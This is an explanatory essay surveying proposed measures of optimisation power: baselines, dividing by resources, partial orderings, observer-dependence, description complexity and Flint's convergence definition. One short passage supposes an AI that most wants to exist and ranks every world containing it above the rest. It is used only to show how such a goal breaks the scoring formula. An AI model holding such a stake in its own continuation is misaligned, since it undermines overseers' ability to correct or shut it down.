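A lottery with odds of one in 14 million illustrates the objection. The player prefers winning to not buying a ticket, and not buying to losing. At baseline, a coin toss decides whether the player buys. Winning then scores 24.7 bits, not buying scores 1 bit and losing scores 0. Averaged over all possible draws, buying scores less than two millionths of a bit, far below the 1 bit for not buying. The average ranks the choices sensibly, but calculating it requires knowing the odds as well as what happened.

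### Four ways to redraw the boundary

Armstrong himself suggested measuring "opposed" optimisation power, which is how much a system achieves when humans want to stop it. This still scores the whole system but changes its environment. An algorithm that rolls down a smooth slope to its goal would score badly once someone started moving the slope. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* similarly suggested putting several optimisers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end. He acknowledged that this works only if the ranking is robust, so that a much higher-ranked agent nearly always wins, and he wasn't sure it was useful when only one agent is present.

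An opposed score also depends on who the opponents are and what they know. Armstrong noted that a very powerful system with almost unachievable goals would get a very low score. He wondered whether the difference between the opposed score and the ordinary one might be a better measure of power, but did not say how to interpret that difference. If a system scores 30 bits unopposed and 25 opposed, opposition lowers its score by 5 bits. A system that scores zero in both cases loses nothing, so a small difference can mean either that a system is robust to opposition or that it is powerless.

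Other commenters wanted to score what a system could achieve instead of what it did achieve. The one who raised the lottery suggested scoring a process by its worst or average result across a set of starting states. Another argued that a self-contained concept should leave out the properties of the environment. He granted that dangerous optimisers are the ones with actual power, but thought it clearer to call optimisation power potentially dangerous in an environment that favours it.

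This separates the agent from its surroundings, so we can imagine the peasant on the throne and the king in the peasant's hut. If the peasant does better in both places, the peasant scores higher. But if the king is good at commanding people and bad at growing food, the result depends on how many of the starting states include a court, so the surroundings still affect the score through the choice of starting states.

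A further proposal was to infer a system's ability from its record. Imagine that the system generated N options at random and chose the best, and ask which value of N makes its results most likely. If the result falls in the top share u of the baseline, the likelihood of a given N is

N(1 − u)ᴺ⁻¹

For a single result in the top thousandth, the best-fitting N is about 1,000. Its base-two logarithm is about 10 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score. If the system's next result is only at the halfway point, the best fit to both results falls to N = 2.9, or about 1.5 bits, although the average of the two Yudkowsky scores is 5.5 bits. The good result now looks like luck, because a system that chose among a thousand options would almost never end up in the middle. This is a more cautious way to use a short record than averaging, but it assumes that N stays the same from one run to the next, so no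 single N fits a king well if he has an army for one run and not for the next.

The narrowest boundary came up in a discussion under *Mathematical measures of optimization power*. One commenter proposed to count as an agent's options only the different signals that could leave its brain. Each signal leads to some probability distribution over states of the world, and so to an expected utility. The score compares the expected utility of the signal the agent sends with the average over all the signals it could have sent. After a second commenter pointed out that the original formula made no sense when the average was zero or negative, they settled on

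(EU − EU_av) / σ

Here EU is the expected utility of the chosen signal, EU_av is the average expected utility over all the options, and σ is the standard deviation of those expected utilities. The result does not depend on the unit or zero point of the utilities.

The aim was to avoid lowering people's scores for disabilities or confinement. If damaged nerves have paralysed someone's arm, no signal from the brain will raise it, so raising it isn't an option and failing to do so doesn't lower the person's score. But if the damage is in the brain, the right signal would still raise the arm, so the brain's failure to send it does count. The second commenter disliked that the score depended on where the injury was. The first replied that this was the whole point of separating optimisation power from power in general, since having less freedom doesn't make a prisoner less intelligent.

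The formula does treat the prisoner as intended. Suppose a free woman can send four signals, three with an expected utility of 0 and one with 8. If she sends the best one, she scores (8 − 2)/3.46, or about 1.7. A prisoner whose best signal is worth only 1, and whose other three are worth 0, also scores 1.7 for sending the best one. But adding 96 useless signals to either list raises the score for the same choice to 9.9. Counting patterns of nerve signals instead of actions could easily add far more than 96 options, so Tyler's old complaint about the size of the space applies to nerve signals too. And if no signal makes any difference, as for someone completely paralysed, the formula divides zero by zero.

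All these repairs assume that the agent has a fixed boundary. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops that assumption in two stages, starting from two earlier measures. Legg's universal intelligence ignores the resources an agent uses, so the agent that scores highest on it would compute forever and never act. "Bounded optimality", which Stuart Russell defined in 1995, scores programs on a given machine. At each step, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second, and takes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one. This meets Tyler's demand that someone specify the limits, and it allows a fair comparison of two programs on that machine, though the comparison may not hold on another.

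Orseau and Ring then put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can change or destroy them. As a result, for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward. No agent can therefore do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

In the last stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The definition no longer needs a time limit, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets. The designer fixes only the length of the initial program. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the world is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, and the agent starts as a small patch of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The agent earns utility as long as the heart survives, and may have to avoid other patterns that drift in from outside. The heart can move away from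 the original cells, and Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may "quickly blur or disappear" once the two interact.

Their measure can still rank starting programs, because it needs a boundary only at the first moment. But the ranking holds only for a particular world, utility function and weighting of future time. The measure defines Armstrong's whole system mathematically and includes the surroundings in that definition.

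### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky distinguished an algorithm's intelligence from its power. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that if intelligence means the ability to shape the world, cutting off a man's limbs instantly makes him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it makes him less powerful. He treated intelligence as the efficient use of resources such as time, computing, memory, senses and limbs, so a man who could shape the world as he wanted without limbs would have to be very intelligent.

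Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once proposed quantifying a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that people should count lines of code as lines spent instead of lines produced. Hardware is also a resource used, so it should count against a system. Yudkowsky judged evolution by its efficiency too, which is why he called it stupid by human standards even though no engineer could yet build a butterfly.

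Some of his readers disagreed with the premise. One imagined a supercomputer AI that thinks at a third-grade level and a mobile phone AI that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. He argued that people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent, because in ordinary English the word refers to power, not efficiency. Another pointed out that tests already differ in whether they limit resources. IQ tests ban mechanical aids and fix the time, although they can't remove the effects of education or genes. In computer Go contests, the aim is to win, and entrants can bring their own hardware.

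Dividing optimisation by the resources used may also hide differences in design, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both get 40 bits per trillion operations. Yet he thought the second was probably better designed, even if both had the same goal and worked in the same domain.

Comparing both minds with blind guessing shows how unequal they could be. Suppose testing one guess takes one operation. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the first mind's 40 bits are no better than chance would achieve with the same budget. Two trillion guesses would usually get about 41 bits, but the second mind got 80. Guessing would need about 2⁸⁰ tries to match that, 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used. Dividing bits by operations hides this difference because bits are a logarithmic measure,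 so each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed.

Dividing the score by running time doesn't solve Tyler's problem of the ten minutes and the ten years either. The exhaustive search that scored 30 bits in ten minutes averaged 3 bits per minute. Over ten years it averaged about one hundred-thousandth of a bit per minute. The same program on the same machine looks more than 300,000 times less efficient because it ran for longer. By this measure, it is usually most efficient to stop early, after the easy bits.

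Subtracting logarithms works better here. A mind's score minus the base-two logarithm of its number of operations is about 0 for the first mind and 39 for the second, and it stays nearly constant for blind search however long the search runs. This difference measures how many bits a mind gains over guessing with the same number of operations. But a program that prints a row of 10 million zeros also gains an enormous number of bits over guessing, so the subtraction corrects for the number of operations but not for the problem's own structure.

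In the 2012 thread, one commenter brought up general AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more elaborate version of division. It averages an agent's success over many goals and environments, then adjusts for the computing resources the agent used. The adjustment still requires deciding how much a given amount of computing should count against a given amount of success.

### Hanson's objection and the partial ordering

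The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that dividing by resources "really won't do". He suggested a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. It can be used to work out how much output grows when one input increases and the others stay fixed. Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ on different tasks. Hanson thought even this was hard, and did not know how to extend it to arbitrary systems. That would require grouping diverse tasks and inputs into a few kinds, and deciding which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence".

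Yudkowsky conceded that dividing output by resources was naive, but asked whether a rate of change was much less naive, since it also divides a small change in output by a small change in resources. He had two further doubts about borrowing from economics, both about what to count.

The outputs of a mind are often one of a kind. Economists can add up tonnes of steel because one tonne can replace another. But two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and an essay that draws on a thousand memories doesn't use them up. Economists solve this by using market prices. Yudkowsky replied that this just leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and somebody there still has to work it out. A society with stupid hedge funds would have stupid valuations. Prices set by a human economy also can't tell us how intelligent that economy is, since a more powerful system might value the same resources very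 differently. (Vanessa Kosoy's later measure of intelligence also has to deal with the prices of resources.)

A production function also takes the tasks as given, but a creative mind may find a way to skip some of them. If an economy reorganised and abolished money, an observer measuring output in dollars could no longer measure it.

The rates at which an agent trades one internal resource for another are no easier to use. Yudkowsky credited Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, with the principle that a well-run mind balances its resources by moving computing power between tasks until no further small move would increase its expected utility. Expected utility then serves as a common measure of value inside the mind. Suppose an observer discovers that a mind would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory. Memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at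 using its processors. The observer can't tell which from the trade unless they already know that the mind is well run.

One commenter questioned whether resources can be defined independently of the goal. He argued that something is a resource if an agent could use it for several purposes and using it for one leaves less for the others. An agent that has used everything on its ultimate goal had no other purpose to save for. On this view, efficiency matters for intermediate steps but not for the final goal. For example, an engineer who cares only about finishing a bridge by Friday has no reason to care whether any steel is left over.

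Yudkowsky still wanted resources to count, because natural selection should not come out as intelligent as humans. He thought human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to biology's. But he recognised that this compares performance with the same resources and doesn't assign a number to anyone, and he wrote that he might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences.

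A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. One natural rule is that a system ranks above another if it does at least as well with every budget and better with some. The invented scores below illustrate this rule for three programs that run on the same machine and attempt the same problem.

| Time allowed | Blind search | Hill climber | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27 bits | 35 bits | 0 bits |
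| 1 hour | 33 bits | 40 bits | 38 bits |
| 1 day | 37 bits | 42 bits | 60 bits |

The hill climber tests small changes and keeps the improvements, so it soon reaches a good result and then gets stuck. The planner studies the problem for several minutes before it produces any result. The hill climber beats blind search with every budget in the table, so the rule ranks it higher. The planner is last after a minute, second after an hour and first after a day, so the rule can't rank it against either of the others.

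Dividing each score by the budget doesn't help, because all the programs in a row have the same budget and their order stays the same. Comparing across rows is worse, because the hill climber's 35 bits in a minute would beat the planner's 60 bits in a day by a factor of over 800, although only the planner ever finds the best solutions. Choosing one row does give a complete ranking, and the choice may be obvious for a practical purpose such as steering a car, where a program can't take a day.

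Memory matters as well as time. With very little memory, the planner might never finish its plan, so the comparison would need a separate table for each amount of memory. Extra resources don't always help. A commenter in the 2008 discussion wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better or would be overwhelmed, and suggested that the ability to use extra resources should itself count towards intelligence. With more kinds of resource, there are more conditions under which the ranking of two systems could reverse, so the partial ordering can rank fewer pairs.

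Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later proposed working with whole curves to find how much extra ability an AI would gain by spending its work on better algorithms, faster computers or more computing power. According to one argument he described, most search spaces are so vast that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power. Work of w units would then return about log(w), and reinvesting the return would give log(w + log(w)), so self-improvement would fizzle out. If w is a trillion and the logarithm has base two, the first return is about 40, and reinvesting it raises the next return by less than a billionth.

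Blind search has a curve of this shape, but the argument assumes that minds do too. Yudkowsky's counterexample was human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and because of the disagreement he wanted people to state their curves precisely enough for historical evidence to rule some out.

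### Bits per second and bits per step

In physics, power is energy per unit of time. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, follows this usage on its terminology page, *Optimization*. It treats changes in a system's state as measurable in bits and defines "optimization power" as the amount of optimisation per unit of time. This avoids using the same name for both a total and a rate.

The analogy with physics works well when a system solves a long series of separate problems. If one scores each game separately, a chess program that wins ten games a day at 100 bits a win gets 1,000 bits a day and about twice as many in two days, just as a lamp uses twice as much energy. But within a single search, the rate keeps changing. The blind search of a million candidates per second gets about 21 bits in its first second and only one more in the next. To quote a rate for it, one has to choose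 a period, which is the same choice as Tyler's between ten minutes and ten years. Even a steady rate increases with the speed of the hardware, so it describes a machine and its program together.

Counting bits per step avoids the dependence on clock speed. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, uses this to predict whether an agent can solve a problem with a given budget before it starts. The predicted cost is

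C_effective = (I_total / I_s) × C_s

where I_total is the number of bits of information the agent needs to identify a solution, I_s is the number it gains per step, and C_s is the cost of a step. If a problem needs 40 bits, and an agent gains 2 bits per step at 3 cents a step, the prediction is 20 steps and 60 cents. An agent with only 50 cents should reconsider. During the search, the agent should choose whichever action it expects to give the most information for its cost.

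This formula can distinguish the earlier examples of subtraction and satisfiability, which optimisation power alone cannot do because both require 1,000 bits. Subtraction reveals about one bit of the answer per step, so it takes about 1,000 steps. In the satisfiability example, testing one combination of true and false values almost always gives the answer "no", so each test reveals on average about 1,000/2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits, and the predicted number of tests is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

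This calculation takes the bits needed to be Yudkowsky's score for finding a solution. Lutati's formal definition is different. It uses the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen candidate is a solution:

I_total = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of candidates that are solutions. With base-two logarithms, this reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the candidates are solutions. If only one in 2⁴⁰ is, it falls to less than a ten-billionth of a bit, because one can be almost certain that a random candidate is wrong. That contradicts the paper's own remark that rare solutions require more information. The paper's procedure for estimating costs uses a more suitable quantity, the uncertainty about which candidate is the solution. For one solution among 2⁴⁰ equally likely candidates, this gives 40 bits.

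Lutati proves that the average cost is never below the prediction, assuming that the expected gain per step never rises during the search. There is also an upper bound:

C_effective ≤ average cost ≤ C_s × (I_total/μ + M/μ²)

Here μ is the lowest expected gain of any step, and M is the largest average of a step's squared gain. Suppose each step on the 40-bit problem gains exactly 2 bits at first, and the gains later shrink to half a bit. Then μ is 0.5 and M is 4, so the search takes between 20 and 96 steps. The prediction can be much too optimistic for an agent that learns quickly at first and then slows down.

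Exhaustive search breaks the assumption, because its gain per step grows as fewer candidates remain. If one of eight boxes contains a prize, finding it requires 3 bits. Opening the first box gives 0.54 bits on average. At that rate, the search would take at least 5.5 steps. But if the first box is empty, opening the second gives 0.59 bits on average, and the gain keeps rising with each empty box. Opening the boxes one by one and inferring the last by elimination takes only 4.4 steps on average. The supposed minimum is therefore too high for exhaustive search, the algorithm that started Tyler and Armstrong's argument.

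Lutati tested the prediction on two tasks. In one, a language model had to find the slope of a line from noisy measurements, choosing where to measure next. The model needed more steps than predicted at every noise level, and the gap grew with the noise. In the other, three programs coloured the points of random networks with three colours so that no two connected points matched, and Lutati counted the partial colourings each program explored. In the densest networks of 15 points, where the prediction was 15, a random program explored 39.5 on average, one that started with the most connected points explored 18.1, and one guided by Lutati's method explored 16.5.

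The prediction did not exceed the actual amount of search in any of the 750 networks. But in every setting the paper lists, the average prediction equals the number of points in the network. A program has to colour each point at least once, so the amount of search could hardly have been lower. The prediction was also 15 for somewhat sparser networks of the same size, where the random program explored 47.4. The tests therefore support using the method to guide a search better than they support using it to measure difficulty.

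Even a perfect prediction would apply only to one agent on one problem. The bits gained per step depend on the agent's methods and on how much the problem reveals in response. The bits needed depend on what the agent believes at the start. If a prize is in one of eight boxes and the agent has no clues, it starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If it has good reason to give the first box a 90 per cent probability and the other boxes equal shares of the rest, it starts with only about 0.75 bits.

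## Is there a neutral baseline to measure against?

Yudkowsky's formula requires the probability that an outcome at least as good would have occurred without optimisation. Nobody can observe this directly, because the optimisation did take place. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong wondered what it would mean to make a million random tries at something. The answer depends on what varies between tries and how often each result comes up, and the baseline distribution has to specify both.

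A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks there is a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room would have been tidy without the robot, so the tidy room scores 11 bits. The table adds two other baselines for the same room and robot.

| What the baseline assumes | Chance of a tidy room | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A flatmate tidies every other evening | 1/2 | 1 |
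| The room almost always stays untidy | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| Twenty objects land at random, each with 16 possible places and one right one | 1/2⁸⁰ | 80 |

Yudkowsky's own descriptions allow more than one of these. *Measuring Optimization Power* refers both to a random selection from the space and to a world with no optimisation processes. The summary in the 2012 rerun of the post refers to how improbable success would be "if that process were not present". If only the robot is removed, the flatmate may still tidy the room, whereas removing every optimisation process also removes the flatmate and whoever built the house.

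Giving all outcomes equal weight makes the score depend on which outcomes are listed, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. With 1,023 ways to break them, anyone who prefers the laws unbroken scores 10 bits for doing nothing. Armstrong found a similar problem in the eight-state example. Suppose the outcomes include every gamble over the eight states, all equally likely. Getting state 7 for certain is then one of infinitely many outcomes and has probability zero, so its score rises from 3 bits to infinity.

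Changing the formula doesn't necessarily help. For example, Scott Garrabrant's idea of scoring how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline also takes the baseline as given.

### Worlds with and without the system

Armstrong pointed out that a final state of the world includes the system itself. When we say that eight states are equally likely, we mean they would be equally likely in a world without the system. But the state the system achieves, say state 6, occurs in a world that contains the system. To score the achievement, we have to decide which worlds without the system count as the same outcome.

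"The same apart from the system" is not enough, because a system can affect everything around it. Most of the matching worlds are also impossible. For example, if the system reliably brings about state 6, no world contains both the system and state 0. Armstrong concluded that the definition needs a coarse-graining, a rule that sorts detailed worlds into groups and treats each group as one outcome.

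For the tidying robot, an obvious rule is to look only at where the objects are, ignoring the robot, its wheel marks on the carpet and the electricity bill. The choice is harder for an AI that most wants to exist, and so ranks every world that contains it above every world that doesn't. Without the AI, the baseline probability of doing as well is zero, so the AI scores infinity even if it sits idle. A rule that ignores whether the AI exists avoids this, but also leaves out what the AI most wants. Choosing a coarse-graining therefore requires looking at the goal.

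One commenter suggested starting from the system's possible outputs instead of final states. The system then exists in every world under comparison, so no matching is needed. But the baseline has to assign probabilities to outputs, and adding useless outputs to the list raises the score, as with the prisoner's nerve signals.

### Forgetting the driver

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, raised a related problem in 2023 using one of Yudkowsky's examples. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will get there, but not which turns your friend will take. You could measure the friend's optimisation power against a baseline driver who chooses an exit at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route gets you there in time, the random driver has a 1 in 59,049 chance of taking it, so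 arriving on time scores almost 16 bits.

But you believe that the friend knows the way and isn't turning at random, so you expect to arrive whichever way the car turns. If you are 99 per cent sure that you will arrive, arriving scores only about 0.01 bits relative to your real beliefs.

To get the 16 bits, you have to forget that the friend is heading for the airport while keeping your beliefs about the roads and the traffic. Demski thought it might often be clear how to do this, but he suspected that a general procedure would need an "agency detector" to identify which part of the world to forget about. If so, you could use the measure to confirm a guess about where an agent is, but not to find agents without one.

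The score also depends on which skills the baseline leaves out. The friend who turns at random still stays in lane and stops at red lights. A driver without those skills would probably crash before the second junction, so arriving would score far more than 16 bits against that baseline.

A reader replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, with meaningful results. If you climb a hill expecting a forest and find rows of suburban houses, you can tell that something has been optimising there. To judge how competent a friend is, you can imagine what a typical person would do in their place. Demski agreed, but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't already rely on a way of detecting agents. The typical person is also a very different baseline from the random driver. Most people with a map would reach the airport, so the friend would score close to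 zero for getting there.

Demski's own proposal uses the observer's real beliefs, so the observer doesn't have to imagine a world without the agent. Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. For example, suppose you learn that your friend is turning left. If you would now turn left too to get to the airport, you regard your friend as optimising for getting there.

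This definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, but Demski showed how to get a partial ordering from it. Carol ranks above Bob if Alice would still follow Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would no longer follow Bob's after learning Carol's. Demski expected such rankings to be consistent with each other but had not proved it.

The rankings also depend on Alice. The same reader objected that children are clearly agents, even though an adult may do everything better. Demski answered that children pursue their own goals in ways that often surprise adults. Where that isn't enough, he suggested judging children from the viewpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data.

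### If you can predict everything, does nothing optimise?

Demski accepted that his definition depends on an observer. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued at length about whether Yudkowsky's measure does too, and whether depending on an observer is a fault.

Garrett Baker objected that the more you know about how an agent works, the less its results will surprise you. If you write an optimisation algorithm yourself, you know where it will end up, so by this measure it seems to stop being an optimiser. He concluded that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer".

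Alex Altair replied that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, and that nobody has to believe there is none. Learning that there is an optimiser removes the surprise but leaves the score unchanged. In the robot example, the 11 bits come from uncertainty about the room without the robot, not about the robot. If the owner decides that the chance of a tidy room without the robot was only one in a million, the score rises to about 20 bits.

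This answers Baker's objection as he stated it, but perfect knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose the world is deterministic and an observer knows exactly what would have happened without the robot. The baseline then gives that outcome a probability of 1 and all others 0. The robot scores infinity if it does any better than that outcome and zero otherwise, so picking up one sock would score the same as cleaning the whole house. The observer could tell that the robot had made a difference but could not use the formula to measure how much. Any score between zero and infinity requires some ignorance or chance in the baseline.

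The commenter who described the robot also suggested replacing imaginary worlds with a controlled experiment. You record what happens to the messy room with the robot, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without it. If the room ends up tidy on one evening in 2,048 without the robot, the 11 bits come from an observed frequency rather than an opinion.

That frequency still depends on how much the setup varies between evenings, since identical setups in a deterministic world would always end the same way. You also have to decide whether to remove the robot, switch it off or replace it with a broom. Measuring a score of 100 bits this way would take around 2¹⁰⁰ evenings. For natural selection, the method would require rerunning the history of life without it, which nobody can do.

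Altair also distinguished the measure from the definition. He defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's number measures how much optimisation is happening. Similarly, objects have lengths, but "a thing that has length" is not the definition of an object. Another commenter found the analogy unconvincing because length seems to be a property of the object, while the probabilities depend on who is measuring. The distinction lets people who disagree about the baseline agree that a system is optimising, but they still need the number to rank systems.

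The same commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the best possible world by your standards and the other gives you a taco, yet their scores differ enormously. A baseline can at least account for the difference between Berkeley and the desert. If you would have had a taco anyway half the time in Berkeley but only one time in a million in the desert, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and about 20 bits in the desert. But the commenter thought that finding these probabilities was "the entire problem", because it requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure.

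Yudkowsky accepted some dependence on the observer from the start. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he said that his test for treating something as an optimiser was epistemic rather than physical. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could predict their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

Philosophers of probability have a similar dispute about where starting probabilities should come from. *Testing for Priors* describes the view of "objective Bayesians" such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. This would prevent two scorers from disagreeing as a matter of taste, but they could still disagree because they know different things. In the eight-state example, someone who has often seen the idle machine end up in the best state will give that outcome a lower score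 than someone who knows only that there are eight states, even if both follow Jaynes's rule.

### Description complexity as a baseline

Altair hoped description complexity would remove the dependence on an observer. The commenter with the taco had complained that if physical disorder is a matter of our uncertainty, ice would melt because we become less certain about it, which seems wrong. Altair answered that an ice cube has a lower description complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows. He thought a system is objectively being optimised if the complexity of its state is falling, though he was still working through the mathematics. *draft inferring minimizers*, from the same project, begins with only an argument by analogy for using complexity this way, then tries to apply it to systems that change over time.

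Falling complexity indicates movement towards order, which may not be what a system's goal requires. *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that description complexity is highest for completely random things. A casino's shuffling machine does its job by making the order of the cards harder to describe, so by Altair's criterion it would be doing the opposite of optimising.

Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, develops a more physical version from work with Aram Ebtekar. He uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door between two halves of a room. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the demon has to keep a record of where the molecules came from, so its free memory limits how much more it can sort. The standard definition of entropy depends on someone's probabilities, but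 the amount of free memory shouldn't change when an onlooker changes their mind about what the demon's memory contains.

Daniel C therefore uses the description complexity of the memory's contents. Suppose the demon has 1,000 bits of memory and has used 600. If those 600 bits follow a simple repeating pattern, the demon can compress them and recover most of the space. If they have no pattern, the demon can't compress them and has only 400 bits left, regardless of what anyone believes.

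This removes the dependence on an onlooker's beliefs, but it still requires conventions. Someone has to choose a universal machine, and also a coarse-graining that groups the physical states so they can be encoded as bit strings. Free memory is also a capacity to optimise, so it doesn't measure how well the demon has achieved a particular goal.

Another option is to give outcomes with short descriptions more weight in the baseline, as the universal prior does for environments. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that extreme solutions to optimisation problems are, under certain circumstances, more likely to have low complexity. Coincidences among these solutions are therefore less surprising than a purely random model implies. With this weighting, Ord's row of identical bits might score only a few dozen bits. Dingle and Hutter also argue that sampling candidates by these weights may be an effective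 way to optimise. If so, the weights are an odd choice for representing a world without optimisation, because the baseline would already favour better solutions.

### Measuring against a fixed agent

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from Dovetail, explains that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is improving its state. Comparing how strongly two systems do so typically requires something more, such as probabilities or a utility function. In 2024, a participant in the AI Safety Camp research programme considered whether a fixed reference agent could supply the probabilities. The reference agent takes the place of the agent being scored, and its results give the probability of each state at each moment. Other agents get bits for reaching states that the reference agent would rarely match.

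If the agents are programs, we can run this comparison. The simplest reference agent always does nothing, but the effect of doing nothing depends on the situation. Doing nothing loses a chess game on time, crashes a moving car, and earns interest on a savings account.

The choice of reference agent can also change the ranking. The 2024 critique compares two agents. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best half the time. The other reaches the second-best state 99 per cent of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. An ordering of the states alone can't rank these agents, but average scores in bits can. The table gives the scores relative to two invented reference agents.

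| State reached | Probability for reference agent 1 | Bits | Probability for reference agent 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second | 1/8 | 2 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1.42 | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| Fourth | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

Relative to reference agent 1, the agent that gambles on the best state averages 2.2 bits and the steadier agent averages 2.0, so the gambler ranks higher. Relative to reference agent 2, the gambler averages 1.7 bits, while the steadier agent still averages 2.0. Reference agent 2 often reaches the third-best state, so the gambler scores few bits when it ends up there.

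The critique also raises problems about time. If a process has no natural end, someone has to choose when to score it. States that are only ranked can't be averaged over the whole history, but one could use the best, worst or median state. Using the best favours an agent that reaches a peak once and then lets everything collapse, while using the worst favours one that merely prevents decline. Requiring each state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude a builder who demolishes an old house to build a better one.

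Adding up bits over time avoids these problems, but it treats the bits as rewards. The critique concludes that an ordering alone may not be a very useful basis for a theory of optimisation. Altair disagreed that anything needs to be added up, because he thinks only the later state matters. If an agent values remembering that something good happened, its memory is part of that later state.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a series of reference systems, each measured against a simpler one. This would help with processes that involve heat, which can look far too powerful if all microscopic states have equal weight. For example, a fridge that cools a glass of water by ten degrees would score more than 10²² bits, because the water would almost never get that cold by chance in a warm room. Measured against a slightly worse fridge, it might score only a few bits.

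But scores from different steps of the series don't simply add up. In the eight-state example, suppose a middling agent is equally likely to reach any of the top four states, and a perfect agent always reaches the best. The middling agent averages 1.9 bits relative to random choice, and the perfect agent scores 2 bits relative to the middling one. Yet the perfect agent scores 3 bits relative to random choice, not the 3.9 bits that adding the two scores would give.

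The reader who replied to Demski preferred to compare what happened with the average over every course of events the system could have followed. This average includes the optimiser's own course, but that makes little difference if most of the others don't rise nearly as far up the ordering. Nobody has to find the agent or choose a replacement for it, but calculating the average requires a weight for each course. The reader accepted the need for weights and thought optimisation is only meaningful relative to some expectation.

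### Flint's alternative

Alex Flint proposed a definition in 2020 that doesn't require a baseline. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side. A building crew finishes the house even if a storm scatters the planks. A line of falling dominoes is not an optimising system, because removing one domino stops it.

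This definition doesn't depend on what an observer knows. Someone who could predict every movement of the ball would still find that it reaches the bottom from all sides, so Baker's objection doesn't apply. The definition also doesn't require finding an agent first. If a system does have a separate optimiser, Flint suggested looking for a part where very small changes can disrupt the whole system. Moving a robot's building materials a metre may hardly matter, while a tiny change to its processor could stop the work completely.

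The definition gives several quantities instead of a score in bits, including the size of the starting set, the size of the target set and the strength of the disturbances the system can withstand. These can rank systems differently. A ball in a deep, narrow bowl withstands harder knocks than one in a wide, shallow dish, but fewer starting points lead it to the bottom. One could get a score in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the starting set's size to the target set's size, so 1,024 starting states leading to one target state would score 10 bits. But if there are infinitely many states, comparing the sizes of the sets requires a measure, and choosing one raises the baseline problem again.

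A complete description of the world also can't converge in this way because, as Daniel C explains, reversible laws can't turn many different complete states into the same final state. Only part of the world can converge, while its surroundings or the agent's memory keep the differences. In Yudkowsky's example, forcing a switch to 1 without knowing its current setting has to release one bit of disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but people care about the switch and not the photon. Whether a system converges therefore depends on which features of the world we look at, so Flint's definition still needs a coarse-graining, although it doesn't have to match worlds that contain the system with worlds that don't.

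Demski thought the definition suits continuing goals better than goals with a date. It can describe a system that tends towards being president, but doesn't work well for one whose goal is to become president in 2030. He was also suspicious of relying on disturbances that may never happen, and questioned whether they were relevant to judging real AI systems.

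## Can different goals be scored on one scale?

In Claude Shannon's theory, an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, whatever the event is about. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and so does the result of an election that either candidate was equally likely to win. A similar theory of optimisation would score a chess program and a vaccination campaign on one scale, although their goals have nothing in common. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for such a theory based on utility functions. They listed the properties a good measure should have, and proved that any measure with six of them is expected utility in a different unit.

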